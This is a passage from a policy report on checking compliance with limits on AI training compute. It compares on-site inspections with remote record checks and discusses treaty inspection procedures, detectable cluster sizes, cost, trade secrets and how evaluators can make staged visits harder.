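A reasonable arrangement would therefore combine one thorough visit to establish what is on the site, instruments or protected logs to monitor it afterwards, and further visits at random or after a trigger. Evaluators embedded at the developer's offices would add evidence about data and safeguards that inspecting a server hall could not provide. None of this would reveal an undeclared cluster at another site, so the evaluator would still need chip sales records and outside observation.

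### Rival states under a treaty

Remote assessment of declared records is not enough to verify an agreement between two states to limit training. These states have the strongest motives to hide violations, and each controls its own territory, companies and records. A missed violation could also change the military balance.

The states would need devices on declared sites, people to protect and inspect those devices, and a way to investigate suspected undeclared sites. The monitoring Cankaya describes for this situation includes controlling the site's perimeter as well as its cables. Inspections help with undeclared sites only if intelligence, satellite images or chip records have already suggested where to look.

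The procedure for requesting such an inspection matters as much as the number allowed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996 but not yet in force, provides one model. A state may request an on-site inspection based on data from the treaty's sensor network or on its own lawfully gathered intelligence. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection within 96 hours of receiving the request. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

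Six days may be long enough to stop an AI training job and wipe the machines, but it leaves little time to remove tens of thousands of chips and their cooling equipment without being seen by satellite. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of proving that an undeclared cluster existed than of proving what it had trained.

The states could also follow the example of 1963 and choose a limit that is easier to verify. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, or roughly 48 MW at 1.5 kW each. That is slightly below the size at which the Federation of American Scientists considers data centres easy to recognise from above. A run of 10^27 operations in 90 days needs about 320,000 chips and 480 MW, which is hard to hide in one place. Even over a year, it would need about 120 MW.

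A higher limit would make cheating easier to detect, but it would permit training that the lower limit forbids. It would also be less effective against a state that split the work among many small sites of about 5,000 chips each. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a model trained with 10^26 operations is and how well each side could respond to a violation discovered late.

### Cost, secrets and staged visits

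Companies commonly object to visits for three reasons, the first of which is cost. Remote methods save travel time and money and, according to ISO and IEC, make it easier to involve technical experts who could not attend in person. This argument is convincing for the small developer, because a $50,000 visit would add more than 1 percent to its $3.5 million rental bill and evaluators would learn nothing important from it.

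The cost argument against site visits is much weaker for a frontier developer. Even a $500,000 visit would be 0.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, and the evaluator would not need to repeat the full count for every model trained on the same cluster. Inspectors who understand large clusters are more likely to be scarce than money. That is a good reason to send them where the criteria point most strongly to a visit, but not to give up visits altogether.

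The second objection is that visitors could steal secrets. In a server hall, a visitor can learn a company's network design, its cooling methods and how many chips it owns, and in a shared building, something about other customers too. But an inspector who counts servers does not need access to the model's weights, code or training data. A remote evaluator with a login to the developer's systems may see far more, and an attacker who steals that login can use it from anywhere.

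Arms-control inspectors have long used a compromise called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing an inspection on short notice may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to chemical weapons. Similarly, a data centre operator could cover its network diagrams and other customers' labels while leaving the servers and cables in view. If it also covered the serial numbers, the inspector could no longer check the equipment against the list, so both sides should agree beforehand on what must stay visible.

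The third objection is that a company can stage a visit. This is true, especially of remote tours, where the company holds the camera. An operator that knows the date can stop a job, tidy the logs and prepare its staff. Under the general standard for certification bodies, a guide normally accompanies each auditor, and the guide may work for the client. The certification body must ensure that guides do not influence the audit, but an inspector who follows a guide along a planned route will see only what is on it.

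Evaluators can make staging harder in several ways:

- They can keep the date secret until shortly before arrival, if the contract permits this.
- They can choose the rooms, racks and serial numbers after they arrive.
- They can concentrate on things that take a long time to change, such as chips, power cables and cooling equipment, and give little weight to what a screen shows that day.
- They can collect fingerprints of the operator's equipment list and job logs before the visit, so that nobody can adjust the records later to match what the inspectors found.

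The last precaution uses both methods. The remote records commit the operator to a detailed account of the site, and the visit tests a part of that account that the operator could not predict.
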